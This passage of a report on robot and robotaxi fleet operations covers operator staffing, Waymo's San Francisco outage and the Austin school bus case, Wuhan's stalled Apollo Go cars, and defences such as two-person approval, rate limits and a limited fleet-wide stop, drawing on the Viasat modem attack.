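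These numbers are too small to support the paper's claim of "complete detection accuracy". A detector that misses one attack in ten would still catch 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. The single false alarm matters more for a large fleet. If 5% of normal checks fail, checking 500 robots every five seconds would produce 25 false alarms per round, or 18,000 an hour. Raising an alarm only after three consecutive failures would reduce false alarms to about 43 an hour if the failures are unrelated, but a robot might act on false commands for 15 seconds before the alarm.

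The tests used one small wheeled robot on Wi-Fi, although the paper's title refers to fleets, and the team has not yet adapted the method to drones. The timing check detects only interference between the station and the robot. If an intruder controls the station itself, the false commands will arrive with the expected timing, and codes calculated with the station's key will also match.

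## Staffing and guarding the control room

Codes and timing checks protect a command only after it leaves the control room. Before that, the fleet depends on its operators, who may be overloaded, mistaken or, in rare cases, dishonest or acting under threat. Staffing affects security as well as service, because an operator with a long queue of requests has little time to notice that one looks wrong.

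### How many machines one person can serve

Researchers call the number of robots one person can keep working the fan-out. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) estimates it from activity time, which is how long a robot works effectively after an instruction, and interaction time, which is how long the person needs to deal with that robot.

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

If a robot works for ten minutes after each instruction and the operator spends two minutes on it each time, one person can keep five robots busy, which is a fan-out of five. The driver of an ordinary car has to steer almost continuously, so the car's running time and the driver's time are nearly equal and the fan-out is about one.

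Interaction time includes noticing which robot needs attention, recalling or working out what it was doing, deciding what it should do next and giving the instruction. Olsen and Wood found that giving the instruction usually took only a small part of this time. They expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grew, and one of their tests fitted this, so the simple division probably makes large fleets look easier to manage than they are.

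The researchers tested the equation with simulated robots searching a maze. Some paid volunteers in the early trials barely tried, so the researchers switched to races among eight people for prize money. With the simplest robots, which stopped at every obstacle, each person kept an average of 1.5 robots moving. With robots that planned a route around the obstacles they could sense, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A smaller screen, which forced people to scroll, raised the effort per robot by 25% to 46%. A ratio that a supplier measured on a quiet test site with large screens therefore won't hold in a crowded city centre. The simulated robots never crashed, and real accidents would make operators check on their machines more often.

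Later estimates are much higher. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often robots needed help while they practised tasks with objects such as a test tube and a brush. It calculated, from tests of one robot at a time, that ten robots would occupy a shared operator 8.5% to 31% of the time. In DARPA's swarm programme, one person directed well over a hundred vehicles as a group, but *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes four years of trials at five urban training ranges that went into one team's system.

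The highest figure, almost 4,800 cars for each busy operator, comes from an estimate for the whole United States. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites the transport researcher Noah Goodall's estimate that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all the country's driving. He assumed that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours. By comparison, Waymo has one assistant on duty for about 43 cars. The 397 hours came from Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate in California, which isn't the same as the rate at which today's cars ask an assistant for confirmation. Goodall's estimate, like the fan-out equation, also uses averages, but a company has to staff for its worst hour. *Reverse to Advance* gives the same warning about its own figures, because an average doesn't limit how many robots call at once or how long they wait.

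Somebody also has to watch the whole fleet. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) separates a fleet manager from the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. It cites research arguing that one person can't do both jobs, because understanding a single scene takes too much attention. If a delivery company leaves one person in charge of 500 robots overnight, nobody is watching the other 499 while that person helps one over a kerb.

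Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studied military drone operators, found that they could become overwhelmed when monitoring many aircraft, and bored and less alert when little was happening. She sees the same risks in robotaxi control rooms, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*. Badly designed controls made things worse. In one case, drone operators who meant to launch a missile shut down the engine instead.

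### The night San Francisco lost power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the late answers added to congestion in some places.

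Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that Waymo recorded nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Fortune put Waymo's fleet in the city in the hundreds, so many of the cars must have stopped more than once, though some accounts reported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

At least three cars obstructed emergency services and one ambulance lost 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo had a phone line for such cases, but the same surge slowed its answers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law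 now requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo attributes the backlog to an outdated rule requiring confirmations. It introduced the rule out of caution during its early deployment and says it worked well in smaller power cuts. It has since given the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but they wouldn't say how many people it had added.

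Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. He warned that thousands of robotaxis might block the roads after an earthquake.

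Before Waymo published its own explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered three possible ones in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, labelling them as speculation. The power cut might have taken down the wireless links, the cars might have rejected everything the assistants proposed, or the company might have sorted and assigned requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who takes requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that can't move until somebody frees the one in front.

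Waymo's account largely supports Koopman. An outdated rule produced the requests, but the harm came from running more cars than the control room could help under that rule. Smith's third explanation also has some support, since Waymo told the hearing that it was creating a triage system for its operational problems. Nobody has published the queue data that would show how much of the delay came from poor sorting.

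### What a surge does to a queue

Waymo doesn't disclose how often its cars ask for help or how long each answer takes, so outsiders have to rely on assumptions. If each of its 3,000 cars sent one request an hour and an assistant spent 45 seconds on each, every hour's requests would take 37.5 hours of work. On average, 37.5 of the 70 assistants on duty would be busy, which seems a comfortable margin.

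| | Normal hour | Demand tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arriving | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Assistants needed | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| Requests that 70 assistants can answer | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| Growth of the backlog | None | 3,400 an hour |

After an hour of tripled demand, a car that joins the end of the queue waits 36 minutes. After two hours, the wait is 73 minutes. Once demand returns to normal, the assistants can clear only 2,600 old requests an hour, so a two-hour surge causes delays for another 2.6 hours.

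The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each answer took 24 seconds, 60 assistants could handle the tripled demand without a backlog. The assumed rate of 43 requests an hour for each assistant may be far too high. Markey (2026), in the letter that opened the Senate inquiry, mentions a former Waymo operator who spoke in 2021 of intervening about 30 times a day, though the fleet was much smaller then and used different software. Waymo also says that cars settle most of their requests before anyone answers, which would shorten the queue. The queue would be longer if cars blocked one another, or if the 70 included Event Response Team members who were busy with crashes and calls from the police.

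A shared pool of remote assistants can also spread delays from one city to another. Waymo served six US cities in February 2026, and by August it was expanding to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If all of them draw on the same assistants, a power cut in San Francisco could delay a response to a car in Phoenix.

Staffing for the surge in this example would take 43 more assistants at every hour of the day, most of whom would usually have nothing to do. Reducing requests is cheaper. The backlog stops growing once 38% of the surge requests disappear. Better software might achieve this, and taking cars off the road certainly would. Zoox wrote in its reply to Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and, when they are under pressure, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre.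 A city could ask every fleet company for the waiting time at which it stops accepting new passengers, and whether this happens automatically or a manager decides.

Dividing a fleet among operators limits how many robots each account can control, but it makes waits longer. With the same assumed rates, an operator with 50 robots at the invented delivery company would be busy 62.5% of the time. The standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives an average wait of 75 seconds. If ten operators shared all 500 robots, the average wait would fall to about 1.5 seconds, but every account could then control every robot. Granting access for one request at a time would keep waits short and limit each account's reach.

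### What seven companies told the Senate

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published its findings on 31 March 2026 and asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate. Two of the companies gave reasons for withholding how often their operators step in. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said the figures were not comparable between companies and could mislead, and Waymo called them trade secrets. Competitors could no doubt learn something from the figures, but a city needs them to check whether a company has enough people on duty. The companies could give them to a regulator in confidence.

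The office also compared signal delays. The table adds what the companies wrote about shifts.

| Company | One-way signal delay | Operators' shifts | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | 12 hours | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | 7 hours 45 minutes | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the operator, 80 back | Not stated | No |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | Not stated | No |
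| Tesla | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work | Up to 10 miles an hour |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 from abroad | About 9 hours | No, apart from a creep-forward tool |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | Not stated | No |

Waymo is the only company with operators overseas, and those in the Philippines need a local driving licence instead of an American one. The office argues that distance makes their guidance slower and riskier. The extra delay of 100 milliseconds is a weak objection, because the advice takes seconds to give and the delays in San Francisco are much longer. The office cites research that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The objection about licences is stronger because the assistants answer questions about American road rules, although Waymo says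 it trains them on those rules.

Delay matters most for Tesla, the only one of the seven whose operators may drive. A car moving at 10 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla wrote that the system checks connection quality before it accepts any command, but did not give the delay or the quality below which it refuses commands.

Delayed video can also mislead a remote adviser. Axios reports that a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, when the light had already turned red.

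Fatigue rules vary by company. May Mobility's operators take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's operators work 12-hour day or night shifts, take breaks away from the desk, and can report fatigue without penalty. None of the companies published error rates, so no public evidence shows whether the longer shifts lead to more mistakes.

### The school bus in Austin

Every company assured Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of an incident that tests that claim. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question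 "is this a school bus with active signals?"

An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car and one behind it. Nobody was hurt.

Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked an American licence or had received old pictures over a slow connection. The assistant was in the United States, so the case is not evidence against the overseas centres. A delay of a fraction of a second seems an unlikely cause because the bus was stopped with its signals on. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered no. Its final report is likely to take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

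The Austin incident shows the limits of the cars' power to reject advice. Waymo's example of a rejection is a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist, so the software had its own reason to wait. In Austin, the car requested help with something its software could not settle, and a check that relies on the same software has little basis for rejecting the answer. The road past the bus may have been clear, which would satisfy a check for collisions, but driving on was still illegal and dangerous. Companies may therefore be right that their cars won't follow an assistant's path into an obstacle, but a wrong answer about what a car is looking at can still mislead it.

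Someone using a stolen account could exploit the same gap, because a deliberately false answer looks like an honest mistake. The car needs rules for cases where a wrong answer could be deadly. It could stay stopped while its own software estimates a reasonable probability that the vehicle is a school bus, or require two assistants to answer separately before it leaves a legally required stop. If 2% of the 3,000 hourly requests in the earlier example needed a second answer, this would add 45 minutes of work per hour, less than one assistant's time. Two people looking at the same blurred picture may make the same mistake, so the second should get a different camera angle if one is available.

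Better wording would also help. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that companies must formalise remote guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it without ambiguity. In Austin, a single question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so an assistant who was sure of the bus but unsure of the signals could give only one answer.

Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software for driving near school buses, but Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another of its cars passed a stopped bus in Austin on 25 March.

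### Operators who misuse their access

Operators may misuse their own accounts for money, out of a grudge, or because someone has threatened their families. Markey warned Waymo in a letter that overseas centres might be more open to "physical takeover by hostile actors", who could gain driver-like control of thousands of vehicles. He cited no incident, and Waymo's assistants can't steer the vehicles. The concern is still reasonable for any site in any country, and most serious where operators can drive the machines or command many of them at once.

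Interiano wrote that Aurora starts recording as soon as a specialist opens the remote assistance software, and links the recording to that person's identity. The other companies described similar measures. May Mobility records its operators' screens and adds every suggestion to the vehicle's log, which gives investigators two records to compare. Tesla's operators can't choose a vehicle, because they connect only when the software assigns them one. This stops an operator from looking for the car of a former partner or a politician, unless someone can get around the assignment.

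Recordings deter operators who fear being caught, but they do little to stop someone who is acting under threat or plans to flee the same day. Reviewers also look at only some of the recordings. If supervisors check a random 2% of sessions, an operator who gives one false answer has a 98% chance of escaping review, while one who gives 43 in an hour has about a 42% chance. Random checks can therefore expose a habit of false answers but will usually miss a single one. Reviewing every answer that contradicts the vehicle's best estimate would be a better use of the same reviewers.

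None of the seven companies said they require a second person to approve a command. They may still do so, since most withheld their internal procedures. Approving every command twice would double the work, so the requirement should depend on how many machines a command affects and how easily someone can undo it. For the invented delivery company, the rules might look like this.

| Command | Who must agree |
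|---|---|
| Answer one robot's question | One operator |
| Stop one robot | One operator |
| Park all the robots in a district | One supervisor, with an instant alert to a second site |
| Restart a parked fleet | Two people at different sites |
| Change the destinations of many robots | Two people at different sites |

One person should be enough to order the robots to park because delay can be harmful, as San Francisco found when Waymo kept its service running into the evening. The robots should pull out of the way before they stop, since a mass stop in the middle of the road would cause the harm that Koopman fears from an earthquake. Restarting can wait a few minutes for a second person to agree.

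The two people should work at different sites, so that one intruder can't threaten both. Each should see the reason for the command and how many machines it affects, and approve it from their own account. Colleagues who trust each other tend to approve without looking. The company can test for this by occasionally sending a harmless but plainly wrong request and counting how many people refuse it.

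Operators also need a way to signal that they are under threat. Alarm companies give customers a duress code, a second PIN that seems to work normally but calls for help. In a control room, such a code could also quietly limit the account to viewing a single machine.

### People who might refuse an order

Insiders usually threaten the fleet company, but sometimes the company, or the government that controls it, gives the harmful order. Suppose an official tells a robotaxi company to keep its car doors locked and drive everyone leaving a protest to a police station. A hundred taxi drivers would each have to comply, and some would refuse, warn their passengers or call a journalist. With driverless cars, one person with the right account might be able to carry out the order. The risk is more serious with police and military fleets, because refusal by ordinary officers and soldiers is one of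 the limits on what their commanders can do.

Suppose each person has a 10% chance of refusing such an order, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 members of a team carry it out is about 12%, compared with 90% for a single operator. Real people influence one another, so one refusal may encourage more, and a frightened team may obey together. One refusal also may not stop the order, since the other 19 can still act. But each extra person is another witness, which makes the order harder to keep secret.

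Adding operators who can each command the whole fleet protects against bad orders, but it also makes a malicious insider more likely. If each operator has a 1% chance of being open to a bribe, a team of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one such person.

Requiring two people to agree helps with both problems. With the same figures, the chance that at least one of them refuses the order is 19%, compared with 10% for a single operator, and the chance that both are open to a bribe is one in 10,000. How many people must approve a command matters more than how many are on shift. Two people are still far fewer than a hundred drivers, so the second approver protects against a corrupt order only if they can refuse without losing their job. Waymo's assistants answer one car at a time, so the people in a position to refuse a fleet-wide order are the few managers and engineers who can direct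 the whole fleet, as they did when they told the cars in San Francisco to pull over.

Drivers can also refuse good orders, for example by staying away when a city needs vehicles to evacuate a flooded district. A fleet that obeys at once is valuable in such an emergency. The case for a second approver is therefore weakest for commands that move machines out of the way and strongest for commands that use them against passengers or people nearby. For police and military fleets, the second approver should report to somebody outside the chain of command that gave the order, such as a judge's office or an independent inspector, and that office or inspector should also receive a copy of the record.

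## Preparing for the loss or capture of the control centre

Approval rules help only while the control centre is working and the company is in charge of it. In a loss, the machines receive nothing from the centre, perhaps because of a power cut, a software fault or a broken link. In a capture, messages keep arriving and pass every check, but an intruder is sending them.

A delivery robot that parks itself after a minute without contact copes well with the loss of its control centre. The same rule does not help if an intruder captures the centre, because contact continues and the intruder can send the robot into the road. Protection against capture comes from limits on the commands the robot will accept from anyone, and from staff who notice the intruder and cut the connection.

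Cutting the connection to a captured control centre stops the intruder from commanding the machines, but it also leaves them without an operator. Managers will hesitate to do it if they expect the machines to stop dead in traffic, which gives the intruder more time. So a fleet company should first decide what its machines do when they lose contact with the centre. In the spring of 2026, machines in a Chinese city handled such a loss badly.

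### About 100 stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, whose largest fully driverless area covers 3,000 square kilometres in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began stopping in the middle of the city's roads. The police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that around 100 cars stopped. A press column published in July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives 80 to 100 and says that several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. The police reported no injuries.

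One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that a journey that should have taken about 20 minutes took him nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and the app still showed the trip as active. He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

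Passengers' experience of the emergency button varied. One man pressed it several times and the system hung up each time, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). He rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, and the rescue staff still did not come. Another passenger got through within seconds, was told there was a network fault, and got out, according to 消费日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), which quotes another newspaper. The cars and the help line failed passengers on the same evening, much as Waymo's emergency line slowed down during the San Francisco power cut.

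Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. Semafor reported that by the end of the month China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and had barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets. In early July most of the Wuhan cars stood under covers in out-of-the-way car parks. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China was authorising robotaxis again. By 3 August people could book an Apollo Go car in three Wuhan districts, all away from the crowded centre, but in one of them some users waited a long time without a car accepting their booking.

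### What is known about the cause

Early on 1 April, the police attributed the stoppages to a suspected system failure and said that the investigation was continuing. "System" could mean the central server, the link or the software in the cars. The company's messages to passengers also left the cause unclear. An automated voice in Lu's car gave a "network issue" as the cause, while the screen in another car reported a fault in the driving system.

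Press reports went further. The July column states, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered their "minimal-risk strategy", the routine a driverless car follows to reach a safe state when it can't go on. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars had stopped at once. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a bad file that every car had received could also have stopped them together. In August 2024 a map fault had already led Apollo Go to suspend operations.

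Baidu had still not disclosed the cause of the stoppage or its repairs by early September, according to 消费日报. A city transport official had promised on 2 April to publish the findings of the investigation. On 18 August the company changed its terms of use, which now list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they book. Nobody has published evidence that an attack caused the stoppage.

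The missing explanation matters to other fleet companies because each possible cause needs a different remedy. A second mobile network would help with a broken link but not with a crashed server, and neither a second network nor a second server would help with a bad map file. In each case, the cars would have done less harm if they had left the traffic lane by themselves. Lu said that his car pulled off the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so at least one car was able to drive but did so only after standing in a live lane for a long time.

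### Stop, pull over, continue or return

A machine's fallback behaviour has to suit the place where it loses contact, and each choice has a cost.

| Fallback | Driverless car | Delivery drone | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Blocks a lane, and other drivers may hit it | Can hover only until its battery runs low; a winged drone can't hover at all | Usually harmless, but not in a lift or a fire exit |
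| Move aside and stop | Needs working sensors and a free space | Needs clear ground, and may come down near people | Needs a stored list of places where it may wait |
| Continue the task | The passenger arrives, but nobody can help if the car gets stuck | The parcel arrives, but nobody can warn the drone of other aircraft | The job gets done, but nobody can clear the corridor in an emergency |
| Return to base | Takes the passenger away from the destination | Needs enough battery for the wind | May need a lift or door that the lost server controls |

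For a robotaxi with a passenger, the best choice is often to continue while it can. At the rate assumed earlier for Waymo, one request for help an hour, a car ten minutes from its destination has about a 15% chance of needing help before it arrives. If that happens, it should pull over, because nobody is there to answer. An empty car should take the nearest legal parking space.

A drone that returns to base when it loses the control centre has to allow for the wind. Suppose a drone flies at an airspeed of 15 metres a second with a wind of 5 metres a second behind it. After eight minutes it is 9.6 kilometres away. The return against the same wind takes 16 minutes, so a drone with a 20-minute battery would run out of power four minutes from base. The drone needs to work out continuously whether it can still get home, and keep a list of closer landing places for when it can't.

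An indoor robot's options after losing contact depend on the building. A hospital robot that stops in a corridor halfway through a delivery could block the route of a bed. It could return to its dock, unless the dock is on another floor and the server that controls the robot also controls the lift. The simplest solution is to mark waiting places on every floor, which take up a little space and need someone to keep them clear.

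The length of the gap in contact matters as well. A car at 50 kilometres an hour takes nearly two and a half minutes to drive through a two-kilometre tunnel. If the tunnel has no signal and the car stops after a minute without contact, it will stop in the tunnel every time. With a longer timer, the operators learn later that something has gone wrong. A better design has the timer trigger a change of plan, such as accepting no new trips, and lets the car choose where to stop.

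A response that works for one machine may fail when the whole fleet uses it. If the invented delivery company's 500 robots all return to two depots, and each robot takes 30 seconds to get through the door, the last one will wait on the pavement for about two hours. Each robot could instead park where it is and set off for the depot after a random delay. Before running any test, a company can find problems like this by using a spreadsheet to work out where every machine would be ten minutes after the server fails.

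### What China's new standard asks

On 30 July 2026 China issued its first mandatory national standard for highly automated vehicles, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 passenger and goods vehicles. In a Level 3 vehicle, a person must be ready to take over when the system signals them to. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, must operate without a driver in the conditions its maker designed it for.

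Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles both need a minimal-risk strategy. Sun Hang, who helped to draft the standard, explained how the strategies differ in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线* (2026). A Level 3 vehicle should aim to stop at the side of the road, where it doesn't obstruct traffic. A Level 4 vehicle should aim to reach a safe area away from traffic, which Sun described as a higher requirement.

The important part is where the car stops. AVSC (2023), an American industry group's guidance on remote assistance, describes a driverless car as designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" when it meets something beyond its abilities. Halting in the middle lane could count as meeting that description. If the July column is right, this is what happened in Wuhan, where the strategy worked as its programmers intended and left the cars on the ring roads. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology reads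 the new standard as requiring cars to pull over rather than stop in the road, according to 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026).

The same column reports that the draft submitted for approval in June also covered remote assistance. Under that draft, when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, the vehicle must respond reasonably with its own onboard systems and must not leave the problem to the remote helper. The final text, public since the end of August, includes requirements on remote assistance in its rules for Level 4 vehicles, according to 电子技术应用ChinaAET's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026).

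Under the French transport ministry's *Automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2024), by contrast, a company whose system relies on remote intervention to operate safely must include that intervention in its safety demonstration, the evidence that the whole system is safe. The company must therefore provide evidence for the link, the server and the staffing, unless it can show that its vehicles are safe without remote help. A regulator can combine this approach with the Chinese rule by asking which situations still need a remote person and what the vehicle does in each of them when nobody answers.

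The Chinese rule will be hard to meet in some places. An elevated road may have no hard shoulder, and a car that has lost its sensors can't safely look for a parking space. The word "reasonable" will also be open to dispute until inspectors have tested many vehicles. The standard provides for track, road and simulation tests, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The standard doesn't cover drones or pavement delivery robots, and a separate standard on vehicle cybersecurity deals with false orders.

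Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has also required companies testing or demonstrating driverless vehicles to get staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to the same guide. This is practical for one car. But if 100 cars stop at once, and a crew needs ten minutes to deal with each car and ten more to reach the next, it will reach its second car after at least 20 minutes, so the company would need about 100 crews. Few companies could have that many ready, which is another reason to make the cars clear the road by themselves.

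### Who should hold the fleet-wide stop

A fleet company needs a single command that takes every machine out of service, in case an update makes the robots ignore kerbs or an intruder starts sending them orders. Stopping 500 robots one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take 83 minutes.

The same command is probably the most dangerous one in the system. An intruder with access to it could deliberately repeat Wuhan at a chosen time, such as the evening of a big football match. Removing the command would leave the company without a quick response to a bad update, but limiting what it does can make it much less harmful. The order should only trigger the parking routine that each machine already holds, so that nobody can use it to halt a car on a railway crossing. A false order would then cost the company an evening's income but leave the roads open. The equivalent for drones is an order to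 land in turn at the nearest prepared site, so that 50 don't arrive together.

Once the command is that limited, the company can give it to several people. A shift supervisor at each of two sites could hold it, using an account that can't restart the machines. Restarting should need two people at different sites, as in the approval rules for the invented company. City emergency officials need a fast way to request the command, but they don't need a login, which an attacker could steal. The maker and the cloud provider shouldn't hold the command at all.

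Sending a command to stop work to one group of machines at a time gives the company time to catch a mistake. If the fleet has ten groups and the order reaches one group a minute, the last group receives it nine minutes after the first. If a second supervisor sees that the order is false and cancels it after three and a half minutes, six groups keep working. When the danger is real, nine minutes may be too long, so two people acting together should be able to send the order to every group at once.

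The stop also has to work while an intruder controls the central server, because the intruder can block any order sent through it. The company can set up a small second server with another provider, with its own key and accounts, and program the machines to accept no order from it except to park. The company then has to protect and test this server too, but an intruder who breaks into it can do little more than park the machines.

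In another design, each machine holds a signed permit to operate that expires after four hours, and renews it every hour from a system separate from the central server. If the company stops issuing permits, every machine parks within four hours, even if the intruder has blocked all other messages. The weakness is that a long fault in the permit system also stops a fleet that is working normally, although an outage of less than three hours does not stop any machines. A shorter permit stops a captured machine sooner but gives engineers less time to repair a fault, so a fleet of heavy vehicles might use one-hour permits, while a fleet of vacuum cleaners might not need permits.

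### The satellite modems of February 2022

The best-documented case of someone using a company's own management system against its equipment is the attack on Viasat, an American company that sold home broadband through a satellite called KA-SAT. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an intruder disabled tens of thousands of Viasat customers' modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

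Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that staff used to manage the modems. The intruder then sent many modems genuine management commands that overwrote data they needed to get online. Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with the modems' software or used the normal update process. The modems accepted the commands because they were valid and came from the management network. A robot fleet whose central server can reset or reconfigure its machines has the same weakness.

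#### Separate groups

All the affected modems were in one section of the network, which a Eutelsat subsidiary ran on Viasat's behalf. Aircraft, ships and government customers whose service Viasat managed directly on the same satellite were unaffected, as were Viasat's other networks.

A fleet company can divide its machines into groups with separate servers, administrator accounts and keys. The groups are not separate if one account still works in all of them, even if the operators' map shows them as different districts. The security lead should check what the groups share, such as the login system, the cloud account and the supplier's support access, because an intruder who takes over a shared part can reach every group.

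Dividing the fleet among independent servers almost eliminates the chance of losing every machine at once, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose 3,000 robots depend on one server that has a 1% chance of capture each year. The average loss is 30 robots a year. With ten independent servers controlling 300 robots each, the average is still 30, and the chance that at least one server is captured rises to nearly 10%. Dividing the fleet is still worthwhile because harm grows faster than the number of machines captured. A city can work around 300 stopped robots, and the company can send staff from the unaffected groups to collect them.

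Splitting the machines into ten groups, each with its own server, means maintaining ten servers, and one neglected server may be easier to break into than a single well-kept one. Three or four groups may suit a small company better. The groups can still share a pool of operators if each operator gets access to a group for only one request at a time.

#### Limits on commands per minute

Viasat saw modems leave the network gradually for more than an hour, then in much larger numbers over about 45 minutes. If 20,000 left in those 45 minutes, the network lost about 440 a minute. A limit of ten resets a minute would have kept the loss over the same period to 450 modems.

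Different commands need different rate limits, and the order to park must be exempt. The invented company sends its 500 robots perhaps 1,000 new destinations an hour, or 17 a minute, so a limit of 40 a minute would leave room for a busy evening. Commands that erase data, restart a machine or change its settings are much rarer, and a limit of two a minute would rarely delay an engineer. At that rate, an intruder would need more than four hours to reset the whole fleet.

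A limit on commands only slows an intruder down. At ten a minute, an intruder who starts on Friday evening can send 28,800 commands by Sunday evening, so reaching the limit has to set off an alarm that wakes somebody up. A separate gateway between the central server and the machines should enforce the limit, because an intruder who had taken over the server could switch off a limit that was one of its settings.

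#### A second person's approval

An intruder on the central server can bypass two-person approval if that server both asks the second person and sends the command. For the few commands that could disable a machine, the machine itself should check for two signatures, made with keys that the server doesn't hold. Updates can be protected the same way, with the maker and the buyer both signing. Requiring two signatures for every command would slow down routine repairs, so a company might require them to reset more than one machine but let a technician standing next to a single robot do without them.

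A machine should refuse some commands no matter how many people have signed them. A remote message should not be able to release an emergency stop that somebody has pressed, which Yarbo's robots allowed, or unlock the doors of a moving car. The manufacturer can build these refusals into the machine, but an attacker who gets a malicious update past its checks could remove them.

#### Recovery without the network

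A factory reset could restore the overwritten modems, but a modem can't download a fix while it is offline. Some customers received a fix over the air, but Viasat had sent distributors nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the time it published its account, five weeks after the attack. The fighting in Ukraine probably made delivery harder there.

A robot should keep a signed copy of its basic software in memory that no remote command can overwrite, so that a technician can restore the robot with a physical button. This copy will be out of date and may contain known weaknesses, so a restored robot should connect only to a repair server until it has the current version.

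The company should keep offline copies of the central server's software, the list of machines with their last known locations, the keys, and the telephone numbers of staff and suppliers. An intruder with an administrator's account can delete any backup that the account can reach, so at least one copy must be kept where no administrator's account can reach it. A printed list is enough for the telephone numbers. Someone has to update these copies every month or so, and the updates tend to stop when the person who does them leaves.

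### A drill that a company can fail

A written plan will contain mistakes that nobody notices until they need it. The invented delivery company could run this drill with 20 robots, first in a yard and then in quiet streets, after telling the police but not the operators on shift. In the third test, the team should give each robot a wrong but safe destination and stay close enough to stop it by hand.

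| What the drill team does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects the robots from the central server | All 20 are out of everyone's way within two minutes, and the shift notices within five | A robot stands in a road or doorway, or the operators' map still shows it working normally |
| Rings the help number on one robot | A person answers within 30 seconds and can say where the robot is | The caller hears a recording, or staff need the lost server to find the robot |
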